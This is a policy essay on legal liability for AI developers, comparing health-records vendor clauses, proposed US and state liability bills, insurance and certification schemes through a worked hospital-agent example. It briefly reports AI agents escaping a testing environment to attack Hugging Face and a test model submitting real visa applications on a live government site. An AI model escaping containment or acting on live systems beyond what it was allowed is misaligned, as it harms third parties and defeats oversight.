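Co, Strasberg and colleagues tested this more directly in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026). Many hospitals buy their drug warnings from a separate company and connect them to their records system. The researchers turned on every warning in one such database, Medi-Span, and gave it most of the Leapfrog test. It scored 94%. The 358 hospitals in the study that used Medi-Span averaged 61.1% in 2017 and 68.8% in 2019. In 2018, these hospitals caught an average of 81% of the orders that could have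 killed a patient, while the database at its factory settings caught all of them.

Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and that company benefits from a finding that hospitals' choices are the problem. The researchers also report that the brand of records system explained only 0.1% of the variation. That figure deserves less weight because more than three quarters of the hospitals used the same brand, so differences between brands could explain little of the variation.

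Still, the newest results support the same conclusion. In 2024, 16 hospitals in one group scored from 26% to 89%, although they all used the same records system and drug database.

Hospitals have reason to turn warnings off, because a doctor who sees dozens of irrelevant alerts a day starts to ignore even the important ones. The 94% score came from a database with every warning on, and that many warnings might be unbearable in a real ward. Vendors share responsibility, because hospitals could leave more warnings on if the software were better at identifying which patients were at risk.

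### Whether the clauses made the software less safe

Scores rose by about 12 points over a decade in which vendors could still demand hold-harmless clauses, so the clauses didn't prevent improvement, though they may have slowed it. There were other reasons for scores to rise. From 2009 the federal government gave hospitals and doctors more than $30 billion to adopt electronic records, and Leapfrog published its results, which gave hospitals an incentive to fix the problems the test found.

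The low scores are equally weak evidence against the clauses, because the test mostly measures how hospitals set up their systems. The strongest objection to hold-harmless clauses concerns faults in the vendor's own code. The test covers only drug orders, so the program that miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls could have passed it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of coding faults.

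The results give vendors a partial defence, because it seems fair for a hospital to pay if it turns off a warning that would have saved a patient. But a blanket hold-harmless clause doesn't divide responsibility according to who caused the harm, as a fair contract would.

They also cast doubt on how much liability alone can achieve. The clauses left hospitals to pay the full cost of injuries, and hospitals controlled the settings, so the simple model of care predicts that they would choose those settings very carefully. Yet some hospitals' systems caught barely a quarter of the dangerous orders. Those hospitals may have judged that more alerts would do more harm than good, or they may not have known how badly their systems performed until they took the test. The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker because patients often don't find out that a missed warning hurt them.

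The limits on gag clauses are also hard to evaluate. Classen's data end in 2018, before the rule took effect. Leapfrog changed the test's content and scoring starting in 2020, so earlier and later scores aren't directly comparable.

A better study would look at vendors' conduct, such as how quickly they fixed dangerous faults and warned other customers. Even then, comparing hospitals that negotiated the clause away with those that accepted it would have the same problem as the comparison of states for Amazon, because both groups generally get the same product.

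## Bills that would shield AI developers and bills that would expose them

Health-records vendors shifted the cost of injuries through contracts with individual hospitals. AI developers use similar contracts with business customers, but a contract generally can't stop an injured person who didn't sign it from suing. Since 2025, some legislators have proposed bills that could block such suits, while others have proposed bills that would make developers easier to sue. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

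### What developers face without a shield

In 2024 a 14-year-old boy killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot from Character.AI, a company whose bots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued over the product's design. Character.AI argued that the bot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claim proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

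Other families have sued, including the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with OpenAI's ChatGPT. But as of December 2025, no court had decided whether a developer was liable in any of these chatbot cases, according to the legal blog Drug & Device Law (2025).

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a different kind of harm, an attack by AI agents. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) distinguishes agents from earlier AI by their ability to act autonomously towards specific objectives. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

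Existing law fits such attacks badly. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The legal scholar Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do what would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody liable under today's law. That may be too pessimistic, because a victim can claim negligence without proving intent, by arguing that the company took too little care in testing or containing the agent. But a hacked business often loses only money, so the economic loss rule could still defeat its claim.

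Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending against a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Section 230 might still protect some developers. It covers information provided by someone else, and a developer could argue that a chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote. The stronger argument seems to be that the company's own product composes the answer. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, have both said they didn't intend it to cover such answers. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from the immunity, but it didn't pass. Section 230 would help a developer less if an AI agent broke into a computer, because the harm would come from what the agent did rather than from anything it published.

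### An accident to test the bills

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to manage prescriptions. Its doctors ask the agent to adjust patients' drug orders to fit new test results. The agent changes the doses overnight with nobody checking, and a flaw in the model seriously injures 120 patients, whose losses total $120 million.

A standard test would have caught the flaw, so the developer was negligent but not reckless. A court finds the developer 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. Without a shield, the developer owes $84 million and the hospital $36 million.

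### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. PYMNTS quotes her as arguing that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained, licensed professionals use their tools responsibly. The bill would replace differing state rules with a single federal rule.

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make a developer immune from civil liability for a product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, testing, intended uses and limitations, and the model specification, which covers the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any that users can't see. The developer would also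 have to tell professionals about known limitations and the ways the product can fail.

These conditions require more openness than health-records vendors offered when they banned hospitals from discussing faults. The specification would include the guidance a company gives to people who rate its model's answers during training. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. But the bill sets no minimum level of safety. A model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which is a weak standard if all of those are poor. The duty to warn professionals covers only known limitations, so a developer that tests less has less to publish, just as YouTube had fewer pirated clips to remove if it didn't look for them.

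A developer loses the immunity if it was reckless or committed wilful misconduct. It can also lose the immunity if it doesn't update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault, but only for later harm that this failure causes. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its product sometimes confuses two drugs, and the product injures a patient on 20 March. The developer still has 11 days to update its documents, so it keeps its immunity unless the patient can show that staying silent was reckless. After the 30 days, it can go on selling the product without fixing the fault, as long as it has documented it and isn't reckless.

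In the hospital accident, the patients are the doctors' clients, so the developer would probably owe nothing if its documents were in order. The patients' best reply is that the bill defines a learned professional as someone who exercises "independent professional judgment" when using tools, and nobody exercised any judgment while the agent changed the doses overnight. A court might accept this argument, though the developer would answer that the doctors used their judgment when they gave the agent the job.

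The hospital would get no protection. It also seems unable to recover the developer's share from the developer, because the immunity isn't limited to patients' claims. In some states the hospital might have to pay the full $120 million. In others, where each defendant pays only its own share and a jury can assign fault to an immune company, the patients might collect just $36 million.

The immunity would override state-law claims, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside professional use. The bill was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress didn't pass it by then. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

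### California's SB 813

In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed using private certification to decide which developers deserve protection. Under SB 813, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have needed a plan for keeping risks acceptably low, and could have withdrawn certification from a developer that fell short. Applying would have been voluntary for developers. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent oversight of AI, backed the bill. It did not pass the state senate.

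If an accident injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used its certificate in court. If such a certificate is a complete defense, the developer in the hospital accident owes nothing, even though it failed to run a standard test. If it only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, the patients can use the missing test to overcome it and collect the $84 million.

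A presumption would still help a careful developer, because victims would have to find evidence of a specific failure. Courts could also still correct a certifier that had been too lenient. That matters because certifiers, like security auditors, compete for business from the companies they judge.

### Illinois SB 3444

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. The bill would shield developers from liability for some of the largest harms an AI model could cause. OpenAI supported it, and Anthropic opposed it.

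The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) applies to "frontier models", defined as models that took more than 10^26 computational operations or over $100 million in computing to train. Its liability shield covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

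The developer isn't liable if it didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met two conditions:

- it published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a report when it released the model, summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took in response.

The protocol must describe the developer's tests, the levels of risk that would prompt action, its safeguards and its security. The bill doesn't require any of these to be good. For instance, the developer must state "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so it can say it won't. It can also redact both documents to protect trade secrets. A developer that fails to follow the protocol after release doesn't lose the shield for that reason alone.

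A developer doesn't have to publish either document for a model if it reasonably expects no material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol also counts as complying if it agrees to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for AI models, or signs an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models and release information about the results. This provision doesn't repeat the requirement to follow the protocol, though a court might infer it.

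OpenAI might have qualified for immunity under SB 3444 largely through things it had already done. It signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 and agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute test its models. The bill also treats a developer as complying if it follows a similar law in another state, and California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. SB 3444 would therefore give such a company immunity without requiring much new care.

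The developer in the hospital accident could probably use the shield if it had published its documents. The 120 serious injuries are above the threshold, and nobody checked the agent's changes. It is less clear whether those changes would have been a crime if a person had made them. Illinois does make it a crime to injure someone recklessly, so each side might argue the opposite of what it normally would. To use the shield, the developer would say that the agent's conduct resembled a crime, and the patients would say that it resembled an honest mistake.

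The bill also has a sharp cut-off at 100 serious injuries. If damages were $1 million per patient, a developer responsible for 99 injuries would owe 70% of $99 million, or about $69 million. With one more injury, it would owe nothing. A cap on liability would address the usual argument for limiting it, that a catastrophe could bankrupt a company, without letting the hundredth injury cancel the other 99 claims.

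The RISE Act and SB 3444 treat human supervision in opposite ways. The table applies to a developer that published the right documents and wasn't reckless.

| Version of the accident | RISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 patients; nobody checks the changes | Probably immune, but open to dispute | Probably immune |
| 120 patients; doctors approve each change | Immune | Liable, because people intervened |
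| 99 patients; nobody checks the changes | Probably immune, but open to dispute | Liable, because too few were hurt |

SB 3444 would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier models. Developers would then lose the shield, along with its conditions, even if the federal law offered no immunity. The Senate referred the bill to its Assignments Committee on the day Cunningham filed it, according to a February copy of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill will die if it hasn't passed when the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

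### The defense Texas has enacted

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It bans AI systems intended for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized risk framework, such as NIST's.

The Texas defense resembles Ohio's data-breach defense, but it doesn't work against victims who sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas act, and the defense applies only to that enforcement. If the hospital accident happened in Texas, the patients could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim, though the developer might offer its compliance with the framework as evidence of reasonable care.

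Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, had a similar defense that also applied only to enforcement by the attorney general. Neither law protected developers from injury suits the way the RISE Act or SB 3444 would.

### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would write product liability for AI into federal law. Drug & Device Law lists four claims the bill would allow: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer (a business that uses someone else's AI system) could be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

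Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue under the bill, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the advocacy group Encode AI. The bill has a section on unconscionable limits on liability that could weaken the contract terms that have protected software vendors for decades.

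Drug & Device Law objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot suits that no court had decided. That's a fair criticism of the findings, but the bill's rules mostly follow familiar product liability law. A stronger objection is that the act would cover any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section guide. Covering earlier harms might compensate more victims, but it can't change how developers tested their products before those harms happened.

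Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 focus on agents. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Stanciuc reports would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further and would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

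The difference would matter if no reasonable test could have caught the flaw in the hospital's agent. The developer would then have met the standard of care, so a negligence claim would fail. Under the CLAIM Act, the developer could still owe its share of the loss if the patients counted as third parties.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

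The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published two model bills for states in July 2026. The first, summarised in the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), uses the same thresholds as SB 3444, which are 10^26 operations and either 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. It would make developers liable even if they had been careful, whereas SB 3444 would excuse careless ones. The institute compares building frontier models to blasting or storing explosives, which are already subject to strict liability.

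The institute's definition of catastrophe also includes serious injury to at least 500 people and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The 120 injured patients are too few to trigger strict liability. Unless the accident also disrupted the hospital badly enough to qualify, they would have to rely on other claims, which the bill leaves in place.

Under this model bill, a developer couldn't argue that its model acted on its own or make a smaller company agree to cover its damages. If several developers had worked on the model, they would be jointly liable, and any developer that paid the whole loss could seek contributions from the others. The bill exempts universities, ordinary users and businesses that only deploy the model.

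It is harsher on open-weight models, whose developers publish the files anyone needs to run or modify them. Developers would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. They can't recall the files or monitor every user, so they would have to decide before release whether they could bear the risk. Supporters would say that this is the right time to decide, but some developers might stop publishing useful models.

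The second bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would suit the hospital's patients better, because it would establish that they could bring a product liability claim. In its summary, the institute argues that companies now benefit from courts' uncertainty on this point.

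| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect | In the Senate since September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Failure to set reasonable limits on hacking abilities | Proposed by October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm by agents, even with reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
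| Institute's strict liability bill | Any catastrophe its model causes | Model text for states, July 2026 |
| Institute's product liability bill | Harm that existing product liability law covers | Model text for states, July 2026 |

### Proposals that mix liability with preemption

A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026 would expose AI developers to lawsuits while protecting them from state rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* reports that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and that federal law would override the states' own AI frameworks.

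In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Mollenkamp reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, submit to outside audits and report incidents, and could face civil penalties, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). If Illinois had enacted SB 3444, these requirements would probably overlap with it enough to end its liability shield.

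Preemption isn't necessarily a liability shield. A federal law could stop Illinois from regulating how companies test their models and still let an injured patient sue for negligence. But if the law's preemption clause covered court judgments as well as regulations, it could block the patient's claim without mentioning immunity. The clause's wording therefore deserves as much attention as how long it would last.

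### What the laboratories had asked for

On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government shouldn't give AI laboratories a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He called liability the best way to guarantee safety and urged Congress not to write the companies "a blank check" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

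Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down. He asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked towards voluntary standards. The request concerned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If three rivals agree to delay their next models, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to limit competition, even if their motive is safety. A waiver would let them talk without that risk, but it wouldn't affect a claim by the hospital's patients.

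Bessent nevertheless described the companies as asking to slow down in return for a waiver on liability. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 gave him some basis for saying that a laboratory wanted protection from injury claims. But it's misleading to attribute the same request to Anthropic, which opposed that bill. A legislature could allow companies to share safety information without releasing them from responsibility for accidents.

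He repeated his position on CNBC the following week. *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the attack on Hugging Face was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, both prefer existing liability law to new rules. Their position at least avoids removing both lawsuits and regulation. But it depends on existing law covering the harm, which is uncertain when an AI agent acts without instructions. Anyone who takes their argument seriously therefore has good reason to support a bill that settles who is liable.

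### Protection for companies that report incidents

Officials have been more willing to consider legal protection for companies that report what went wrong. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

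The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm. It warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", Stanciuc reports. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

At its 12 November meeting, the task force also discussed how companies in critical sectors such as banking and energy could report weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to an administration statement cited in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Michael separately described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

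According to Reuters, the statement offers the legal protection to operators of critical infrastructure, who would often be the victims of an attack. Other accounts extend it to AI developers. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reported that the task force was encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, cited an unnamed official in putting the period of leniency at 12 months, but Reuters mentions no such period, so that detail is doubtful.

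Even the broadest of these accounts concerns only penalties from federal agencies. An agency can decide not to fine a developer, but only Congress or a state legislature could cancel a patient's negligence claim.

There is a good case for protecting the report itself, because a developer might otherwise keep quiet to avoid creating evidence against itself. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats protects some information this way, but a bank is still liable if its poor security let hackers in. A similar rule for AI could stop patients from using the developer's report in court but let them use other evidence to prove that a test was missing. Waiving liability for the accident would go much further, because a careless developer could then avoid liability by reporting the accident afterwards.

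*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that developers currently have a lot of discretion over what they disclose. Reuters reports that companies revealed several incidents only weeks or months after they happened, sometimes after independent researchers had found them. Mandatory rules also miss some incidents. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

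U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve how the government tracks AI incidents. The Great American AI Act would instead require large developers to report incidents and penalize those that don't. If a company must report, the government has less need to offer it immunity in exchange for cooperation.

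## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

An AI developer has something in common with most of the firms that obtained liability shields. It sells software under contract, as CrowdStrike does. People can misuse its product, as Herrick's former boyfriend misused Grindr. And it often supplies a tool whose output a professional is supposed to check, as health-records vendors do. How far the earlier cases apply depends on who gets hurt, who could have prevented the harm, whether anyone knows what reasonable care is, how quickly that knowledge goes out of date, and whether the developer could pay damages.

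### Customers and bystanders

A business that pays for access to a model is in much the same position as Mortenson, the contractor with the faulty bidding program. Its contract probably limits the damages it can recover. But it can test the model before relying on it and switch to a competitor if the results are poor, so the developer has some reason to take care even if nobody can sue.

A teenager who becomes attached to a chatbot is a customer too, but has much less influence. Spier and Van Loo cite a study that attributes about 30% of social media use to problems of self-control. They argue that addicted users can't punish an unsafe platform by leaving, although free-market models assume that users can. The same is probably true of some chatbot users.

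Other victims never chose the product. The patients in the hospital accident didn't pick the agent that changed their doses, and Hugging Face didn't choose the OpenAI agents that attacked it. Market pressure protects victims like these least, and the RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 could both block their claims.

### Who could have prevented the harm

Websites and marketplaces could argue that someone else had written the post or made the battery, but an AI developer can't make that argument about a flaw in a model it trained. In the hospital accident, a standard test would have exposed the flaw before any doctor used the model.

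Deliberate misuse is a harder case. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers shouldn't be liable in tort for what their customers do with a model. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy. Negligence liability depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable. Since intelligence underlies almost everything people do, it's hard to name a misuse that a developer couldn't have foreseen. Ball also worries that victims will sue whoever has the most money. If someone did harm with Manus, a Chinese agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if it had contributed very little.

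This is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse. It's weaker against negligence liability, because a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. A phone company can't do much about fraud without listening to calls, but a developer can train its model to refuse criminal requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests, and Ball says only the developer could take primary responsibility for the tasks on that list. The main exception is open-weight models, which their developers usually can't monitor after release.

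Often several parties could each have reduced the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that exempting any one of them from liability encourages that party to do too little. It criticizes the fact that the person who approves an AI system's last step may be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The RISE Act would often have this effect in hospitals. But making only developers liable would also be a mistake, because the settings a hospital chooses can matter as much as the software.

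### Standards and how quickly they date

Copyright law could tie a safe harbor to a simple task, removing the file listed in a notice, but AI safety has no task that simple. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance that an outside audit could give. The first matches the best current practice, and at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so a legislature that granted immunity for passing an audit today would have to accept that a dishonest company might have fooled the auditors.

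Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues say that even a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the length of task an agent can complete on its own is doubling roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. Ohio's data-breach law gives companies a year to adopt a new version of a security framework. If an AI law allowed the same delay, a developer could keep its protection by following rules meant for much weaker agents.

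Dempsey's proposed minimum standard, which would hold developers liable for well-known flaws, is a better starting point for AI than immunity for following an approved process because it would go out of date more slowly.

### Harms larger than the firm

The hospital accident would cost its developer $84 million, which a large company could pay. Some of the harms that SB 3444 covers could be thousands of times larger.

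Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $200 million safety measure would cut the chance to 0.05%, saving society $500 million in expected harm. But the developer can't pay more than $100 billion, so the measure cuts its expected payout by only $50 million. The developer would rather keep the $200 million, even under strict liability with no shield.

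The developer would need $400 billion in assets before liability alone made the measure worthwhile. The threat of losing customers can't supply the missing incentive, because a bankrupt firm has no more business to lose. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a similar point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

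Refusing a shield is still worthwhile. Without one, the developer has a $50 million incentive to reduce the risk, enough to justify spending $40 million on a safety measure. A shield would remove that incentive. But opponents of bills like SB 3444 can't assume that defeating the bills would make developers take enough care against the very largest harms.

### Compulsory insurance

One remedy, usually modeled on the nuclear industry, is to make developers carry insurance. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that developers should be strictly and exclusively liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves. They would have to insure against the risk. Exclusive liability means victims could sue only the developer, which reduces litigation and makes the insurer's total exposure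 easier to limit.

The effect of insurance depends heavily on the amount of cover. If the developer in the example had to carry $5 billion of insurance, the $200 million measure would save its insurer only $2.5 million in expected claims, so the insurer wouldn't insist on it or offer much of a discount for it. Closing the gap would take $300 billion of cover. Trout and colleagues think AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate. Insurers now cover AI agents mostly by accident, under older policies that don't mention them, and some are adding exclusions.

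Insurance could still make developers more careful in other ways. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when it reduces harm despite moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. Insurers can inspect a firm, charge more for bad practice, refuse cover or pay for safety research. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurance helps most where firms were already taking too little care because they couldn't pay for a disaster, were racing rivals or were overconfident. If the developer's founders believed the risk was a tenth of its true size, they would think the measure saved only $5 million. An insurer with a more realistic estimate could correct that, at least for the part of the loss it covers.

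Trout doubts that the market will produce this kind of insurance on its own, and favours a narrow mandate for catastrophes. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual owned by the developers, so that each had a stake in the others' safety. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single developer, because a developer that insures itself is no better able to pay. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that someone can price a disaster that has never happened. Insurers normally learn from past claims, and Trout and colleagues expect claims data to lag behind AI.

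*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that governments insure the losses private insurers won't cover, at prices that reflect risk. In the example, a fair charge for the $900 billion that the developer couldn't pay would be $900 million, falling to $450 million if it adopted the measure. Including the $50 million it would save on losses it pays itself, the developer would gain $500 million from the measure, the same as society. A flat charge would remove the $450 million saving, because the developer would pay the same whether or not it took the measure.

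### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had taken such a risk, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that might have occurred.

Suppose the flaw behind the trillion-dollar harm also has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and the $200 million measure halves both chances. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident add only $2.5 million to the developer's expected saving from the measure. If the court would also award $6 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the expected saving rises by another $150 million, to $202.5 million. That exceeds the price of the measure, so the developer takes it.

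Those punitive damages are 60 times the victims' loss. The Supreme Court has indicated that awards of even ten times the loss will rarely be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that Weil's proposal would be unprecedented and might violate the right to due process. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

In replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes a more basic problem, which is that developers might prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. In the example, a $20 million filter that stopped the smaller accidents would save the developer $305 million in expected damages but leave the disaster as likely as before. Weil's answer is to base punitive damages on how closely preventing the small harm correlates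 with preventing the large one, which makes the jury's task even harder. Weil also accepts that the proposal can't do much about a disaster that is unlikely to give any warning.

### Direct regulation

A regulator could require the $200 million measure and fine any developer that didn't take it. A $300 million fine would be enough to deter a developer that was sure to be caught, and a company with $100 billion could pay it. Nobody would have to wait for an accident or work out what a trillion-dollar claim was worth.

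A regulator needs to know which measure works. It might require an expensive test that catches nothing, or take two years to approve a better one. Liability leaves that choice to the developer, who usually knows more. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until direct regulation arrives. Weil has a good case for harms a developer can pay for, since a company that expects to pay the full cost has reason to look for the best precaution. But even clumsy regulation is better for the largest harms, which a developer couldn't pay for.

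### Certifiers that compete

The best case for an AI safe harbor is that liability can be too weak an incentive for safety. If adopting a safety measure would save a developer only $50 million in expected liability, the public might get more safety by giving up some of its right to sue in exchange for the developer's firm promise to adopt the measure.

Ball proposed a trade of this kind while a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that backed California's SB 813. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the trillion-dollar harm would come from misuse, a certifier could insist on the $200 million measure, and the developer would agree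 if the protection saved it more than that in claims of all sizes.

Ball argues that specialists would write better standards than judges and juries, who see only the cases that victims bring and that don't settle. Ball also cites an estimate that the federal program for vaccine injuries delivers 85% of damages to victims, a far larger share than tort suits do.

The protection is much narrower than the RISE Act's. It wouldn't cover the hospital accident, since nobody misused the agent, or the attack on Hugging Face. More than a year before that attack, Ball wrote that OpenAI should probably face liability if one of its models escaped a testing environment and began defrauding people. Ball would also consider weakening or removing the protection above a threshold such as $500 million of property damage. SB 3444, by contrast, protects developers only when the harm is enormous.

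*Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark, inspired much of Ball's plan. In the paper's version, the government sets the result it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Because companies have to take part, the government doesn't need to offer them a liability shield.

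The obvious danger, as with security auditors, is that developers will choose whichever certifier asks least of them.

Ball replies that the government could revoke a lax certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all its clients at once. Careful developers would then avoid certifiers with careless clients. This threat helps, but perhaps not much. Suppose the protection is worth $500 million to a developer, and there's a 1% chance that the certifier will lose its licence because of another client's accident. The developer's expected loss is $5 million, so it would still choose the lax certifier if that saved it $20 million in safety spending. A government might also hesitate to remove protection from several large companies because of one company's mistake.

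Hadfield and Clark have a better reply for common harms. If the government checks results, a certifier can't win business by letting its clients have more accidents. But checking results doesn't work for rare disasters. With ten clients that each have a 0.1% chance of disaster a year, a certifier would expect one disaster every hundred years. If it let the risk double, it would expect one every fifty, and nobody could tell the difference in time to act.

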